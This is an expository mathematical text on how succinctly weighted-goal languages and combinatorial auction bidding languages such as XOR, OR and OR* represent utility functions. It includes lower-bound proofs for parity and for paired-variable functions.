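If a language allows only formulas with at most k atoms, for some fixed k, then no other language of weighted formulas can be strictly more succinct. Uckelman and colleagues prove this by counting formulas. Their proof bounds the size by a polynomial in n, but the definition asks for a polynomial in size(G), and a goalbase about two of a thousand variables can be tiny. It is enough to count only the variables that matter:

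- Suppose u depends on m variables. Every goalbase for u, in any language, must mention all of them, so its size is at least m.
- Take a goalbase for u in the language with the length limit. Setting all other variables to false in its formulas doesn't change u, and it never makes a formula longer.
- Up to equivalence, at most c · m^k formulas with at most k atoms remain, where c depends only on k. After merging equivalent ones, the goalbase contains at most c · k · m^k atoms.

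The size is therefore at most c · k · size(G)^k for any competing goalbase G, which is polynomial in size(G) because k is fixed. The argument works for cubes, clauses and general formulas and for their positive versions, whether all weights are allowed or only positive ones. Merging goals requires that sums of allowed weights are also allowed. If 1 were the only allowed weight, a value of one million would take a million goals.

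Any two languages with such a limit are therefore equally succinct, even if their limits differ. For example, positive cubes with at most three atoms are as succinct as general formulas with at most three atoms. A 3-additive function of twenty variables needs at most 3,820 atoms in positive cubes, and if it depends on all twenty variables, it needs at least 20 in any language. The theorem is useful mainly when k is small, because with k = 10 there are 616,666 positive cubes over twenty variables, more than half the number of entries in a full table.

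### Languages with little in common

Comparing languages only on the functions they share has odd consequences. The list of weighted atoms is the smallest goalbase for every additive function, and atoms can't express anything else. So the language of atoms is as succinct as any other language of weighted formulas, even though it can't express the wish for lime and mango together. Uckelman and colleagues note that it ties with every other language, which is true of the languages they compare because all of them allow atoms as goals. The explicit form doesn't allow them, and it needs 2^n − 1 entries for u(X) = |X|, where n weighted atoms are enough.

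As a result, the relation is not transitive. Atoms are at least as succinct as general cubes, and positive cubes are at least as succinct as atoms, but positive cubes are not at least as succinct as general cubes. The function that gives 1 point to every bundle with exactly one item takes n general cubes, one for each such bundle, but 2^n − 1 positive cubes.

Positive cubes and positive clauses, both with positive weights, also count as equally succinct. The cubes represent only supermodular functions and the clauses only submodular ones, so they share only modular functions, which both write as the same list of atoms. The tie is therefore no help to a bidder whose items interact, because at most one of the two languages can express that bidder's utility function.

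Some inferences are still safe:

- If L' contains every goalbase of L, then L' is at least as succinct as L, because the translation can leave everything unchanged.
- If L2 is at least as succinct as L1, and L3 at least as succinct as L2, then L3 is at least as succinct as L1, provided that L2 can represent every function that L1 and L3 share. In the example with cubes and atoms, the middle language fails this condition.
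- A language that contains two incomparable languages is strictly more succinct than both. If it had a short translation into one of them, that translation would also work for the other, and the two wouldn't be incomparable.

### Rival definitions

Chevaleyre and colleagues had used a stricter definition in 2006. Under it, L' is at least as succinct as L only if everything in L can be translated into L' with at most polynomial growth. This relation is transitive, and it can be used to determine whether a system that uses L could switch to L' without losing anything or storing much more. But it can't be used to compare how succinct two languages are when each expresses something the other can't.

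Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004) apply the same criterion to rankings in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, and require a translation to preserve the whole ranking. Research on logical inference often requires a translation to preserve only the most preferred outcomes. That would be far too weak here, because a single cube with n literals can specify a bidder's favourite bundle without helping an auctioneer who has to give that bundle to someone else.

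Under the demanding definition, a language can count as more succinct than another only because it is more expressive. Everything in the language of atoms translates into positive cubes, but (p and q, 1) doesn't translate back. Positive cubes would therefore count as strictly more succinct than atoms, although they don't shorten any function that atoms can express. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, encountered this problem with languages that are built from statements like "if I leave now, I prefer to fly" and differ greatly in what they can express.

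Fargier and Mengin keep the demanding version of "at least as succinct" but add a condition to "strictly more succinct": the gap in size must appear among preferences that both languages can express. By this standard, positive cubes are at least as succinct as atoms but not strictly more so. The definition suits families of nested languages, where one wants to know how much space each added feature saves. Another advantage is that if one language is strictly more succinct than another, so is every language that contains the first.

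Cadoli and colleagues relax a different requirement, set by Gogic and colleagues, that a translation preserve exactly the same outcomes. Their counterexample is a variant of ordinary logic in which every formula must have the form "x1 and F", where F is any formula about the other variables. This variant should count as equally compact, since it only adds one useless atom, but it can't express "not x1". They therefore allow a translation to change the outcomes as well as the formula, as long as a circuit of polynomial size can convert the outcomes. Without the size limit, the conversion could use an exponentially long lookup table, which could hold the information that the formula is supposed to express.

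Applying Cadoli and colleagues' criterion to utility functions would make some large gaps in succinctness disappear. Suppose one language allows only cubes of atoms and another only cubes of negated atoms, such as "not p and not q". A bonus for having all n items takes one goal in the first language and 2^n in the second. But if we describe each bundle by the items missing from it, the two languages swap roles, so they would count as equally compact under this criterion. That is reasonable for a program that can convert bundles as it reads them, but the stricter definition is a better guide for people who have to write down their preferences about the items they receive.

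The definitions of Chevaleyre and colleagues, Uckelman and colleagues, and Fargier and Mengin differ only when one of the languages being compared can represent a function that the other cannot.

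## Exponential gaps between languages of weighted formulas

To separate two languages, we need functions that have short goalbases in one language but only long ones in the other. Finding the short goalbases is usually easy, but it is hard to prove that the other language has no short goalbases for the same functions.

### Counting the only representation

Each utility function has at most one representation in positive cubes, so we can find its size in that language by writing down that goalbase and counting its goals. The function "at least one item" is worth 1 for every nonempty bundle and 0 for the empty one. General cubes can represent it with two goals, (true, 1) and a cube with weight −1 that is true when every item is absent.

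In positive cubes, each atom gets weight 1, each pair −1, each triple 1, and so on with alternating signs. A bundle with three items satisfies three atoms, three pairs and one triple, so its utility is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total is 1 for every nonempty bundle because a nonempty set has as many subsets of odd size as of even size, and the empty subset, which is even, gets no weight here. Every positive cube except "true" has a nonzero weight, so the goalbase has 2^n − 1 goals. For twenty items, that is 1,048,575 goals with 10,485,760 atom occurrences in total, while the long cube in the two-goal version has 20.

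The function "all items", which is worth 1 for the full bundle and 0 for every other, also needs exponentially many positive clauses. Again, clauses with an odd number of items have weight 1, and those with an even number have weight −1. The full bundle satisfies every positive clause, and all the weights add up to 1. Any other bundle fails to satisfy the clauses built entirely from its missing items. By the same count, their weights also add up to 1, which leaves 0 for the bundle. Uckelman and Endriss proved this gap in *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals*, using a similar count of odd and even subsets.

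| Language (any real weights) | Goals for "at least one item" | Goals for "all items" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| positive cubes | 2^n − 1 | 1 |
| positive clauses | 1 | 2^n − 1 |
| cubes | 2 | 1 |
| clauses | 1 | 2 |

Positive cubes and positive clauses are incomparable in succinctness. Cubes are strictly more succinct than positive cubes, and clauses are strictly more succinct than positive clauses. Positive formulas include both positive cubes and positive clauses, so they are strictly more succinct than either.

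If a function needs only positive weights in positive cubes, writing it in positive clauses never takes fewer goals, setting aside "true", which is not a positive clause. A positive cube becomes a set of weighted positive clauses, one for each nonempty subset of its atoms, with a sign that depends only on the subset's size. For example, (p and q, 4) becomes (p, 4), (q, 4) and (p or q, −4). When several cubes with positive weights contribute to the same clause, their contributions have the same sign and can't cancel, so the clause with the same atoms as a cube always remains. Uckelman proved that positive clauses can be much longer for such functions but listed the other half of the comparison as unknown. The argument also works with cubes and clauses swapped, so positive cubes are never shorter for coverage functions.

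### Why cubes and clauses tie

General cubes and general clauses are equally succinct, which Uckelman and Endriss call surprising given that their positive versions are incomparable. The translation between them negates each formula, flips the sign of its weight and adds a goal for "true". We can merge the goals for "true" into one, so the new goalbase has at most one more goal than the old one. The positive languages can't use this translation, because the negation of "p and q" is "not p or not q", which is not a positive clause.

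Mixing cubes and clauses in one goalbase saves almost no space either, because we can translate the clauses into cubes and leave the existing cubes alone. If a bidding system already accepts cubes with arbitrary weights, accepting clauses as well would therefore barely shorten its users' bids, though it might make some wishes easier to state.

### Tables against formulas

The explicit form is also a language of cubes. In a table over p, q and r, the entry for the bundle {p, r} corresponds to the cube "p and not q and r", which is true only in that outcome. These complete cubes mention every variable, and no two are true together, so each weight must equal the utility of its outcome and each utility function has only one representation.

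We have seen that u(X) = |X| takes n positive cubes but 2^n − 1 table entries, and that "exactly one item" takes n table entries but 2^n − 1 positive cubes. The last count follows from Möbius inversion, which gives the cube on a nonempty set X the weight |X| · (−1)^(|X|−1), because X has |X| subsets with exactly one item and each contributes (−1)^(|X|−1). These weights are 1 for atoms, −2 for pairs, 3 for triples and so on. They are never zero, so every nonempty set needs its own cube. Tables and positive cubes are therefore incomparable in succinctness, as Chevaleyre and colleagues pointed out. General cubes include the formulas of both, so they are strictly more succinct than either.

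Chevaleyre and colleagues give an even more extreme example, a function worth 1 for the empty bundle and 0 for all others. It takes only one entry to write as a table, but writing it with positive cubes takes all 2^n of them, including "true".

Positive clauses can express "exactly one item" with n + 1 goals, or 21 for twenty items. One goal gives n points for having at least one item, and for each item x, another goal subtracts a point for having at least one item other than x. A bundle with one item gets n − (n − 1) = 1, and a bundle with two or more gets n − n = 0. But positive clauses are still incomparable with tables, because "all items" takes one table entry but exponentially many positive clauses, while |X| takes only n atoms but exponentially many table entries.

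### Marginal contribution nets

Researchers who study cooperation between agents faced the same problem of size, because a coalitional game assigns a value to every group of agents and so has the same mathematical form as a utility function over bundles. Ieong and Shoham's *Marginal Contribution Nets* (2005) proposed describing such games by rules of the form "pattern → value". A group's value is the sum of the values of all rules whose pattern it matches. With the rules "a and b → 5" and "b → 2", agent b alone is worth 2, and a and b together are worth 7.

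Each basic pattern lists agents who must be present and agents who must be absent, so it is a cube. A basic marginal contribution net is therefore the same thing as a goalbase of cubes, and every result about the size of one applies to the other.

In one of Ieong and Shoham's applications, a recommendation system, a group is worth the number of different products its members know about. For a single product, the group's value is "at least one item" over the agents who know it. Ieong and Shoham use one rule per agent, which applies if that agent is present and all earlier ones are absent. At most one rule applies to any group, so no value has to be subtracted. For 20 agents, this takes 20 rules with 210 atoms in total. The two-goal version in cubes is shorter but uses a negative weight.

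Agents who can replace each other are harder to describe when a task needs several of them. *A Tractable and Expressive Class of Marginal Contribution Nets and Its Applications* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a task that requires agent x1 and either x2 or x3. This can be written as one general formula, "x1 and (x2 or x3)", but it takes two rules as cubes, "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3 and not x2". The number of cubes grows quickly as the task includes more such choices.

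### Paired variables

Suppose there are 2n agents and n skills, with two agents for each skill, and a task is worth 1 point to any group that has all the skills. One goal is enough:

((x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and … and (x2n−1 or x2n), 1).

It contains each variable once. Cubes don't have unique representations, so exhibiting a long goalbase of cubes proves nothing by itself. But if all weights are positive, a short argument shows that at least 2^n cubes are necessary:

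- Every cube in the goalbase must contain x1 or x2 as an unnegated atom, and the same holds for every other pair. Otherwise the cube would be true in some group without either agent of a pair, and would give positive value to a group that should get 0.
- Consider the groups with exactly one agent from each pair. There are 2^n of them, and each is worth 1, so each must satisfy at least one cube.
- No cube can be true in two of these groups. The groups would differ on some pair, say with x1 in one and x2 in the other. The cube requires x1 or x2, and whichever it requires is missing from one of the groups.

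With N = 2n variables in total, the bound is 2^(N/2). Uckelman and colleagues adapted this proof for goalbases, but in the printed version they conclude that the size is in O(2^N). That is an upper bound, and the proof establishes a lower bound.

The bound is exact. For each pair, "x1 or x2" splits into "x1" and "x2 and not x1", which are never true together. Each way of choosing one part from every pair gives a cube, and the resulting 2^n cubes together represent the function. For twenty variables, that is 1,024 cubes with 15,360 atoms, compared with 20 atoms in the single formula.

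The first step of the proof fails if negative weights are allowed, because another cube can then correct one that gives value to the wrong groups. Elkind and colleagues wrote that they believed the bound still held. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2008) mentions a more complicated proof for general weights but omits it.

### Parity and the Fourier argument

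Uckelman and colleagues used a different function, parity, to separate general formulas from cubes with arbitrary real weights. Parity is 1 if the number of items in the bundle is even and −1 if it is odd, so adding or removing any item changes the utility of any bundle.

"The number of items is even" can be written as a short formula. If the items are split into two halves, the total is even exactly when both halves have an even number or both have an odd number. The formula therefore uses an "even" and an "odd" formula for each half, so doubling the number of items quadruples the length. The formula for one item has one atom, so the formula for n items has n² atoms whenever n is a power of two. Uckelman and colleagues give n² as the maximum for all n, but this construction needs slightly more for other values, such as 10 atoms for three items and 448 for twenty, though never more than 9n²/8.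 If E is this formula, the goals (true, −1) and (E, 2) represent parity.

The proof that cubes can't do nearly as well, which Uckelman credits to Chevaleyre, uses Fourier analysis. Here, that means writing a function as a weighted sum of parities over different sets of variables. For a set S of variables, let χ_S(X) be 1 if X contains an even number of the items in S, and −1 if it contains an odd number. There are 2^n of these functions, one for each S, and every utility function is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. For example, the function that is 1 when p and q are both true and 0 otherwise is

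1/4 − (1/4)·χ_{p} − (1/4)·χ_{q} + (1/4)·χ_{p,q}.

If only p is true, then χ_{p} and χ_{p,q} are −1 and χ_{q} is 1, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The degree of a function is the size of the largest set S with a nonzero coefficient. The degree is 2 in this example and n for parity over all n variables.

**Cubes with few literals have low degree.** The atom p equals (1 − χ_{p})/2, and "not p" equals (1 + χ_{p})/2. A cube is the product of its literals, so a cube with k literals expands into a sum of χ_S terms in which each set S has at most k variables. Adding such cubes together never produces a larger set.

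This rules out a goalbase for parity in which every cube is short. But a single cube with n literals has degree n, so we still have to rule out goalbases in which many short cubes produce most of parity's values and a few long ones correct the rest.

**A function of low degree can't even approximate parity.** Let V be the set of all variables, and suppose a function g of degree t agrees with the parity function χ_V on a collection A of at least three quarters of all bundles.

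- Multiplying χ_V by χ_(V\S) gives χ_S, because the items outside S count twice and cancel.
- Within A we can use g in place of χ_V, so χ_S equals g · χ_(V\S) there. If S has at least n/2 items, V\S has at most n/2, and the product has degree at most t + n/2.
- So within A, we can replace every parity over a large set by a sum of parities over sets of at most t + n/2 variables. Every function on A is then a sum of such parities.
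- A function on A can have any value at each bundle in A independently, so we need at least as many parities as A has bundles. At least three quarters of all sets must therefore have at most t + n/2 members.
- Only about half of all sets have at most n/2 members, so about a quarter must have between n/2 and n/2 + t. No single size accounts for more than a fraction of about 0.8/√n of all sets. So t must be at least c√n for some constant c, and c = 0.3 works for large n.

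**The long cubes have too much to correct.** Take any goalbase of cubes for parity and call a cube short if it has fewer than c√n literals. The short cubes together have degree below c√n, so their total differs from parity in more than a quarter of all bundles. At least one long cube must be true in each of these bundles. But each literal halves the number of bundles in which a cube is true, so a long cube is true in at most 2^(n − c√n) of them. Correcting a quarter of all 2^n bundles therefore takes at least

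(2^n / 4) / 2^(n − c√n) = 2^(c√n − 2)

long cubes.

This bound grows faster than any polynomial, but it is weak for domains of realistic size. With c = 0.3, it guarantees only two cubes for 100 variables, but 2^28 (about 268 million) for 10,000 variables.

### A stronger bound by counting

Elkind and colleagues independently proved that parity needs at least (3/2)^(n/2)/2 cubes, a much better bound that comes to about 319 million for 100 variables. They describe parity as a game in which a group succeeds if it can choose one leader and divide the other members into two equal teams. An odd group is worth 1 and an even group 0, so the function differs from the one above only by a constant and a change of scale.

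Their proof uses subcubes, which are the sets of bundles that satisfy some cube. The alternating sum of a function u over a subcube D is the total utility of the bundles in D with an even number of items minus the total utility of those with an odd number. D is active for u if this sum is not zero. If u is the sum of several goals, its alternating sum is the sum of theirs, so a subcube active for u must be active for at least one goal. Elkind and colleagues choose a subcube at random and show that it is unlikely to be active for any given cube. A small goalbase therefore cannot represent parity, because some subcube would be active for parity but not for any of the goals.

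Counting the subcubes exactly, instead of choosing one at random, gives a shorter proof and a better bound:

- There are 3^n subcubes, since each variable can be true, false or free. All of them are active for parity with values 1 and −1, because every bundle in the subcube contributes 1 to the alternating sum.
- A cube C activates D only if C is true in exactly one bundle of D. If it is true in more than one, some variable is free in both, and switching it pairs off even bundles with odd ones, so that everything cancels.
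- For each variable, two of the three choices for D meet this condition. If C contains a literal for the variable, D must fix it the same way or leave it free. If C doesn't mention the variable, D must fix it as true or as false.

So each cube activates exactly 2^n of the 3^n subcubes, and parity needs at least (3/2)^n cubes. For 100 variables, this lower bound is about 4 × 10^17, while the Fourier argument gives a lower bound of only two.

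For twenty variables, the lower bound is 3,326 cubes. The minimum is at most 59,049, because parity over two variables can be written with three cubes: (true, −1), (p and q, 2) and (not p and not q, 2). If we divide the twenty variables into ten pairs and multiply the ten goalbases together, we get 3^10 = 59,049 cubes.

The same method proves what Elkind and colleagues believed about paired variables. To form a subcube, we set one variable in each pair to false and either set the other to true or leave it free. This gives four choices per pair and 4^n subcubes in total. Exactly one bundle in each subcube has every skill, so all of these subcubes are active. A cube can treat a pair in nine ways, and checking them all shows that it meets the condition for at most two of the four choices. Each cube therefore activates at most 2^n of the 4^n subcubes, so at least 2^n cubes are needed, whatever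 their weights.

### The comparisons left open in 2009

The summary table in the 2009 paper by Uckelman and colleagues has many empty cells, each involving at least one language without unique representations. They thought the most interesting open question might be how much space is lost by giving up negation compared with giving up "and" or "or", as in positive formulas versus general cubes. They expected the remaining questions to need difficult proofs.

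With arbitrary real weights, positive formulas are strictly more succinct than cubes. The formula for the paired variables contains no negation, but expressing it with cubes takes at least 2^n goals. Conversely, the earlier rule for removing a negation turns any cube into two positive formulas. For example, (p and not q and not r, 4) becomes (p, 4) and (p and (q or r), −4). This at most doubles the number of atoms, apart from the occasional "true". Cubes and clauses are equally succinct, so positive formulas are also strictly more succinct than clauses.

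In 2006, Chevaleyre and colleagues conjectured that general formulas are strictly more succinct than cubes, and that they are strictly more succinct than positive formulas. The parity function confirms the first conjecture. The second is false, because negative weights can replace negation with only a polynomial increase in size.

Parity, for example, can be written without negation. The goal (true, 1) gives every bundle 1 point. A goal for "at least one item" subtracts 2, one for "at least two items" adds 2, one for "at least three items" subtracts 2, and so on. The utility therefore alternates between 1 and −1 with each added item.

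For an arbitrary weighted goal (F, w), let n be the number of variables in F and count only those items. First move all negations inward until they apply only to atoms. If a bundle has exactly k items, then x is missing exactly when at least k of the other items are present. So we can replace every "not x" in F with that condition to get a positive formula F_k that agrees with F on bundles of k items. Then, for each k from 0 to n, we write two goals:

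((F_k and at least k items) or at least k + 1 items, w)

(at least k + 1 items, −w)

If a bundle has more than k items, both goals are true and their weights cancel. If it has fewer, both are false. If it has exactly k, the second is false and the first has the same truth value as F. Together, the goals for all k represent (F, w).

The last thing the translation needs is a short positive formula for "at least k items". Leslie Valiant proved in 1984 that "more than half of the items" has a positive formula of length about n^5.3, and padding it with constants gives the other thresholds. The translation is therefore polynomial, so positive and general formulas are equally succinct. For n = 20, though, n^5.3 is about eight million, several times the number of entries in a full table.

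These results rank the formula languages with real weights by succinctness. Positive cubes and positive clauses are the least succinct and are incomparable with each other. Cubes and clauses are tied above them, and positive formulas and general formulas are tied as the most succinct.

If only positive weights are allowed, the paired variables still show that cubes can be exponentially longer than positive formulas. But both translations that remove negation use subtraction, which requires negative weights, so they no longer work. The translation between cubes and clauses fails for the same reason, although Ieong and Shoham's trick for "at least one item" can still turn clauses into cubes. It splits a clause with k literals into k cubes, at most one of which can be true at a time. Each cube has the clause's weight, and together they use k(k + 1)/2 atoms. Cubes with positive weights are therefore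 at least as succinct as clauses with positive weights.

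## Taking the maximum instead of the sum, and the languages of auction bids

So far, the utility of an outcome has always been the sum of the weights of the goals it satisfies. The rule for combining weights is part of the language, because a different rule can turn the same goals into a different function. For example, suppose there is a goal (a, 1) for every item a. Under summation, a bundle X is worth |X|, the number of items in it. If a bundle is instead worth the largest weight among its satisfied goals, every nonempty bundle is worth 1 and the empty bundle is worth 0.

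*Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation* (Uckelman and Endriss, 2008) works out what changes when the maximum replaces the sum. The journal article *Compactly representing utility functions using weighted goals and the max aggregator* (2010) covers the subject at greater length. An outcome that satisfies no goal has no largest weight, so it is often useful to add the goal (true, 0).

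Under the maximum, a goal that joins formulas with "or" can be split into separate goals of the same weight. The goal (p or q, 4) means the same as the two goals (p, 4) and (q, 4), because a bundle with both items still gets only 4. Clauses can therefore express no more than literals, although under summation they can express every function. Atoms express the unit-demand functions, in which a bundle is worth as much as its best item.

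Positive cubes with positive weights express only some supermodular functions under summation, but under the maximum, positive cubes express every nonnegative monotone function. To represent such a function u, we give the cube on each set X the weight u(X). A bundle satisfies exactly the cubes on its subsets, and because u is monotone, the largest of their weights is the bundle's own utility.

### How long a maximum-based goalbase must be

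Under the maximum, the utility of every outcome is the weight of some goal, so a goalbase needs at least as many goals as the function has different values, whatever formulas it uses. Under summation, a goalbase can produce many more values than it has goals. If we number the items from 0 to n − 1 and give item i the weight 2^i, the value of a bundle is the number whose binary digits show which items it contains, so all 2^n bundles have different values. For twenty items, this function needs 20 goals under summation but 1,048,576 under the maximum.

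A utility function with few values can still need a long goalbase. Suppose there are twenty items, and a bundle is worth 1 if it contains at least ten of them and 0 otherwise. In positive cubes, this takes one goal for each set of ten items, 184,756 in all, plus (true, 0). Each set needs its own goal because a bundle of exactly those ten items must satisfy some cube of weight 1, and if that cube omitted any of them, a smaller bundle would be worth 1 too.

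When we take the maximum, cubes with negated atoms are no more succinct than positive cubes, unlike under summation. If a goal such as (p and not q, 4) belongs to a goalbase for a monotone function, the bundle {p} is worth at least 4, and so is every larger bundle. We can therefore delete "not q" without changing the function.

Uckelman extends this argument to all formulas. The proof moves negations inward until they apply only to atoms, then replaces each negated atom with "true". But this replacement can change the function. For example, ((p and not p) or q, 5) gives 5 points exactly when q is true, but it becomes (p or q, 5), which also gives 5 points when only p is true.

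The conclusion that positive formulas are as succinct as general ones is also false. If a monotone function takes only the values 0 and 1, joining all the weight-1 goals in a representation of it with "or" gives a formula for it. Bruno Cavalar and Igor Oliveira proved in 2023 that some monotone functions have formulas of polynomial length with negation but not without it. Negation can therefore save more than a polynomial factor under the maximum, but it saves at most a polynomial factor under summation.

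For functions that aren't monotone, a representation by cubes under the maximum can be very long. Let a bundle be worth 1 if it has an odd number of items and 0 otherwise. A cube of weight 1 has to include every variable, because changing one it leaves out would make the number of items even. Each odd bundle therefore needs its own cube, which with twenty variables makes 524,288 cubes. Under summation, 59,049 are enough.

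### Sum against maximum

Uckelman's thesis compares five pairs of languages directly:

| Under summation | Under the maximum | Result | Deciding functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive cubes | positive cubes, positive weights | incomparable | values 2^i; "at least one item" |
| positive clauses | positive cubes, positive weights | incomparable | values 2^i; "all items" |
| positive cubes | atoms | maximum strictly more succinct | "at least one item" |
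| positive clauses | atoms | equally succinct | unit-demand functions |
| atoms, positive weights | cubes, positive weights | summation strictly more succinct | \|X\| |

Atoms under maximum can represent some unit-demand functions more compactly than positive cubes under summation, and the comparison covers only unit-demand functions. For example, "at least one item" needs n goals with atoms but 2^n − 1 with positive cubes.

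Positive clauses are nearly as compact as the atoms. If a, b and c are worth 2, 3 and 6 and only the best item counts, the clauses are (a or b or c, 2), (b or c, 1) and (c, 3). For n items, the clauses contain up to n(n + 1)/2 atoms (the thesis gives n(n − 1)/2, which is too few), or 210 for twenty items. This is longer than a list of 20 atoms, but the growth is only quadratic, so the two languages count as equally succinct.

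In the last row, the maximum needs many goals because it doesn't add their weights. Representing |X| with cubes under the maximum requires a separate goal for every bundle, because a cube that gives k points to a bundle of k items must not be true in any smaller bundle. That makes 2^n goals, although the function has only n + 1 values. With richer formulas, n + 1 goals would be enough. These are (true, 0) and, for each k from 1 to n, a goal of weight k for "at least k items".

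### XOR bids and OR bids

The main practical use of the maximum is in combinatorial auctions. An atomic bid (S, p) offers price p for the set of items S, and a bidder usually submits several. In *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Nisan (2000) compared the common ways of combining these bids. He assumes that the empty bundle is worth nothing and that bidders can throw away unwanted items, so adding items never lowers a bundle's value.

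In the XOR language, the auctioneer may accept at most one of the atomic bids, so a bundle is worth the highest price attached to any set it contains. In the OR language, the auctioneer may accept any number of bids that don't overlap, and the bundle is worth the highest total price that can be reached this way. Consider the three bids ({p, q}, 5), ({q, r}, 4) and ({r}, 2), with weighted cubes under summation for comparison:

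| Bundle | XOR | OR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {r} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {p, q} | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {q, r} | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| {p, q, r} | 5 | 7 | 11 |

For the full bundle, OR accepts the bids on {p, q} and {r}. It can't also accept the bid on {q, r}, because each item can be used only once. Under summation, q and r count towards every goal that contains them.

An XOR bid is equivalent to a goalbase of positive cubes with positive weights under the maximum. It can therefore express every valuation that meets Nisan's assumptions, but it can't express dislike of an extra item. Endriss (2009) points out in *Bidding Languages* that the bid ({a}, 7) XOR ({a, b}, 5) still assigns both items together a value of 7.

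OR bids can express exactly the superadditive valuations, in which two bundles without common items are never worth less together than the sum of their separate values. They can't express "one of these two, but not both", since ({a}, 1) OR ({b}, 1) gives the pair a value of 2. Endriss's slides describe the class as supermodular, which is too narrow. For example, three OR bids of 1, one for each pair of three items, give a valuation that is not supermodular, because {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1 each, while their union is worth 1 and their intersection 0.

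OR is strictly more succinct than XOR for valuations that both languages can express. If an XOR bid represents a superadditive valuation, changing every XOR to OR leaves the valuation unchanged, because bids on disjoint bundles never add up to more than the value of the combined bundle. The difference in size can be exponential, since the valuation |X| takes n atomic bids in OR and 2^n − 1 in XOR.

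### Combining OR and XOR

A bidder who wants one item more than a second, and a second more than a third, can't use OR and may need a very long XOR bid. An OR-of-XORs bid joins several XOR groups with OR, so the auctioneer may accept at most one atomic bid from each group. Suppose the first of three items is worth 5, the second 3 and the third 1, whichever items they are. The bid has three groups:

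- ({a}, 5) XOR ({b}, 5) XOR ({c}, 5)
- ({a}, 3) XOR ({b}, 3) XOR ({c}, 3)
- ({a}, 1) XOR ({b}, 1) XOR ({c}, 1)

With two items, the best choice takes one from the first group and one from the second, for a total of 8. Nisan calls such valuations downward-sloping and symmetric, meaning that only the number of items matters and no item adds more than the one before. The same construction represents any such valuation of n items with at most n² atomic bids, which is 400 for twenty items. XOR alone would need over a million if every item adds something. The construction fails if a later item adds more than an earlier one, because the auctioneer would then take the higher price first.

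An XOR-of-ORs bid lets the auctioneer choose one OR group and accept any bids within it that don't overlap. It suits a bidder who needs items of a single colour. If p and q are red, r and s are blue, and each item is worth 1, the bid is

(({p}, 1) OR ({q}, 1)) XOR (({r}, 1) OR ({s}, 1)).

The bundle {p, q, r} is worth 2, because only the two red items count. With n items, half of them red and half blue, this monochromatic valuation takes n atomic bids. Nisan proves that OR-of-XORs needs about 2 · 2^(n/2):

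- A bundle of k red items is worth k, and no atomic bid may offer more for a set than the set is worth. So the accepted bids for that bundle must each offer exactly 1 per item. The same holds for blue.
- A red bid and a blue bid of this kind can't be in different groups. OR would allow both, and the bidder would pay for both colours.
- Every red bid therefore shares a group with every blue bid, which puts all of them in one group.
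- The auctioneer can accept only one bid from that group, so every nonempty set of red items and every nonempty set of blue items needs its own.

For twenty items, that makes 2,046 atomic bids instead of 20.

The opposite gap comes from the valuation min(K, |X|), for someone who can use at most K items. OR-of-XORs can express it with at most K · n atomic bids. For K = √n/2, Nisan proves that XOR-of-ORs needs at least 2^(n^(1/4)) atomic bids. The two languages are therefore incomparable, though this lower bound grows slowly. With 10,000 items and K = 50, it is only 1,024 atomic bids, far fewer than the 500,000 for OR-of-XORs. The lower bound doesn't exceed K · n until there are more than half a million items.

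### Dummy items

The OR* language, which Fujishima, Leyton-Brown and Shoham introduced in 1999, has the same rule as OR but lets each bidder invent dummy items. Nobody values a dummy item, and no other bidder can mention it, but two bids that contain the same one overlap, so the auctioneer can't accept both. For example, if d is a dummy item, ({a, d}, 1) OR ({b, d}, 2) means the same as ({a}, 1) XOR ({b}, 2).

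One dummy item for each XOR group is enough to translate an OR-of-XORs bid. For XOR-of-ORs, each pair of bids from different groups needs its own. The example with two red and two blue items becomes

({p, d1, d2}, 1) OR ({q, d3, d4}, 1) OR ({r, d1, d3}, 1) OR ({s, d2, d4}, 1).

Each red bid shares a dummy item with each blue bid, while bids of the same colour share none. Twenty items still need only 20 atomic bids, which use 100 dummy items in total, ten in each bid.

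Nisan shows that this works for any nesting of OR and XOR. A formula with s atomic bids becomes an OR* bid with s atomic bids and at most one dummy item per pair of bids, because a dummy item can only prevent bids from being accepted together. OR* is therefore strictly more succinct than both OR-of-XORs and XOR-of-ORs. Nisan didn't know whether it is also strictly more succinct than arbitrary OR/XOR formulas. Bidders wouldn't have to see the dummy items, because an interface could let them mark which bids exclude each other.

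Even OR* can't compactly express what Nisan calls the majority valuation, which is 1 for any set containing at least half of the items and 0 otherwise. No atomic bid may offer money for fewer than n/2 real items, so each set of exactly n/2 items needs its own bid, however many dummy items there are. Twenty items need 184,756 atomic bids, the same number as with positive cubes under the maximum. General formulas can express the valuation as a single goal, which stays short for large n because "at least k items" has a formula of polynomial length.

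### Auction bids compared with goalbases

Uckelman compares these languages with weighted goals under summation. Any XOR bid can be turned into positive formulas with positive weights, with at most quadratic growth. As in the earlier construction for monotone functions, each increase in price gets one goal. The XOR bid from the table above becomes

(r or (q and r) or (p and q), 2), ((q and r) or (p and q), 2), (p and q, 1).

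A bundle containing q and r but not p satisfies the first two goals and is worth 4. Since the function |X| is short in positive formulas and long in XOR, positive formulas are strictly more succinct than XOR.

OR and positive cubes are incomparable, as two functions on twenty items show. If a bidder gets a point for every pair of items in the bundle, positive cubes need one goal per pair, or 190. OR needs a separate atomic bid for each of the 1,048,555 bundles with at least two items, because combining two disjoint bundles always creates new pairs between them. If instead each item can belong to only one pair, the value of a bundle X is |X|/2 rounded down. OR then needs 190 atomic bids, and positive cubes need 1,048,555 goals, with weights 1 for pairs, −2 for triples, 4 for sets of four and so on.

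The following table gives the smallest number of atomic bids or goals for twenty items, leaving out (true, 0):

| Function | XOR | OR | OR* | Positive cubes, sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| number of items | 1,048,575 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| at least one item | 20 | impossible | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| number of pairs | 1,048,555 | 1,048,555 | 1,048,555 | 190 |
| half the number of items, rounded down | 524,287 | 190 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
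| at least half of the items | 184,756 | impossible | 184,756 | 616,666 |

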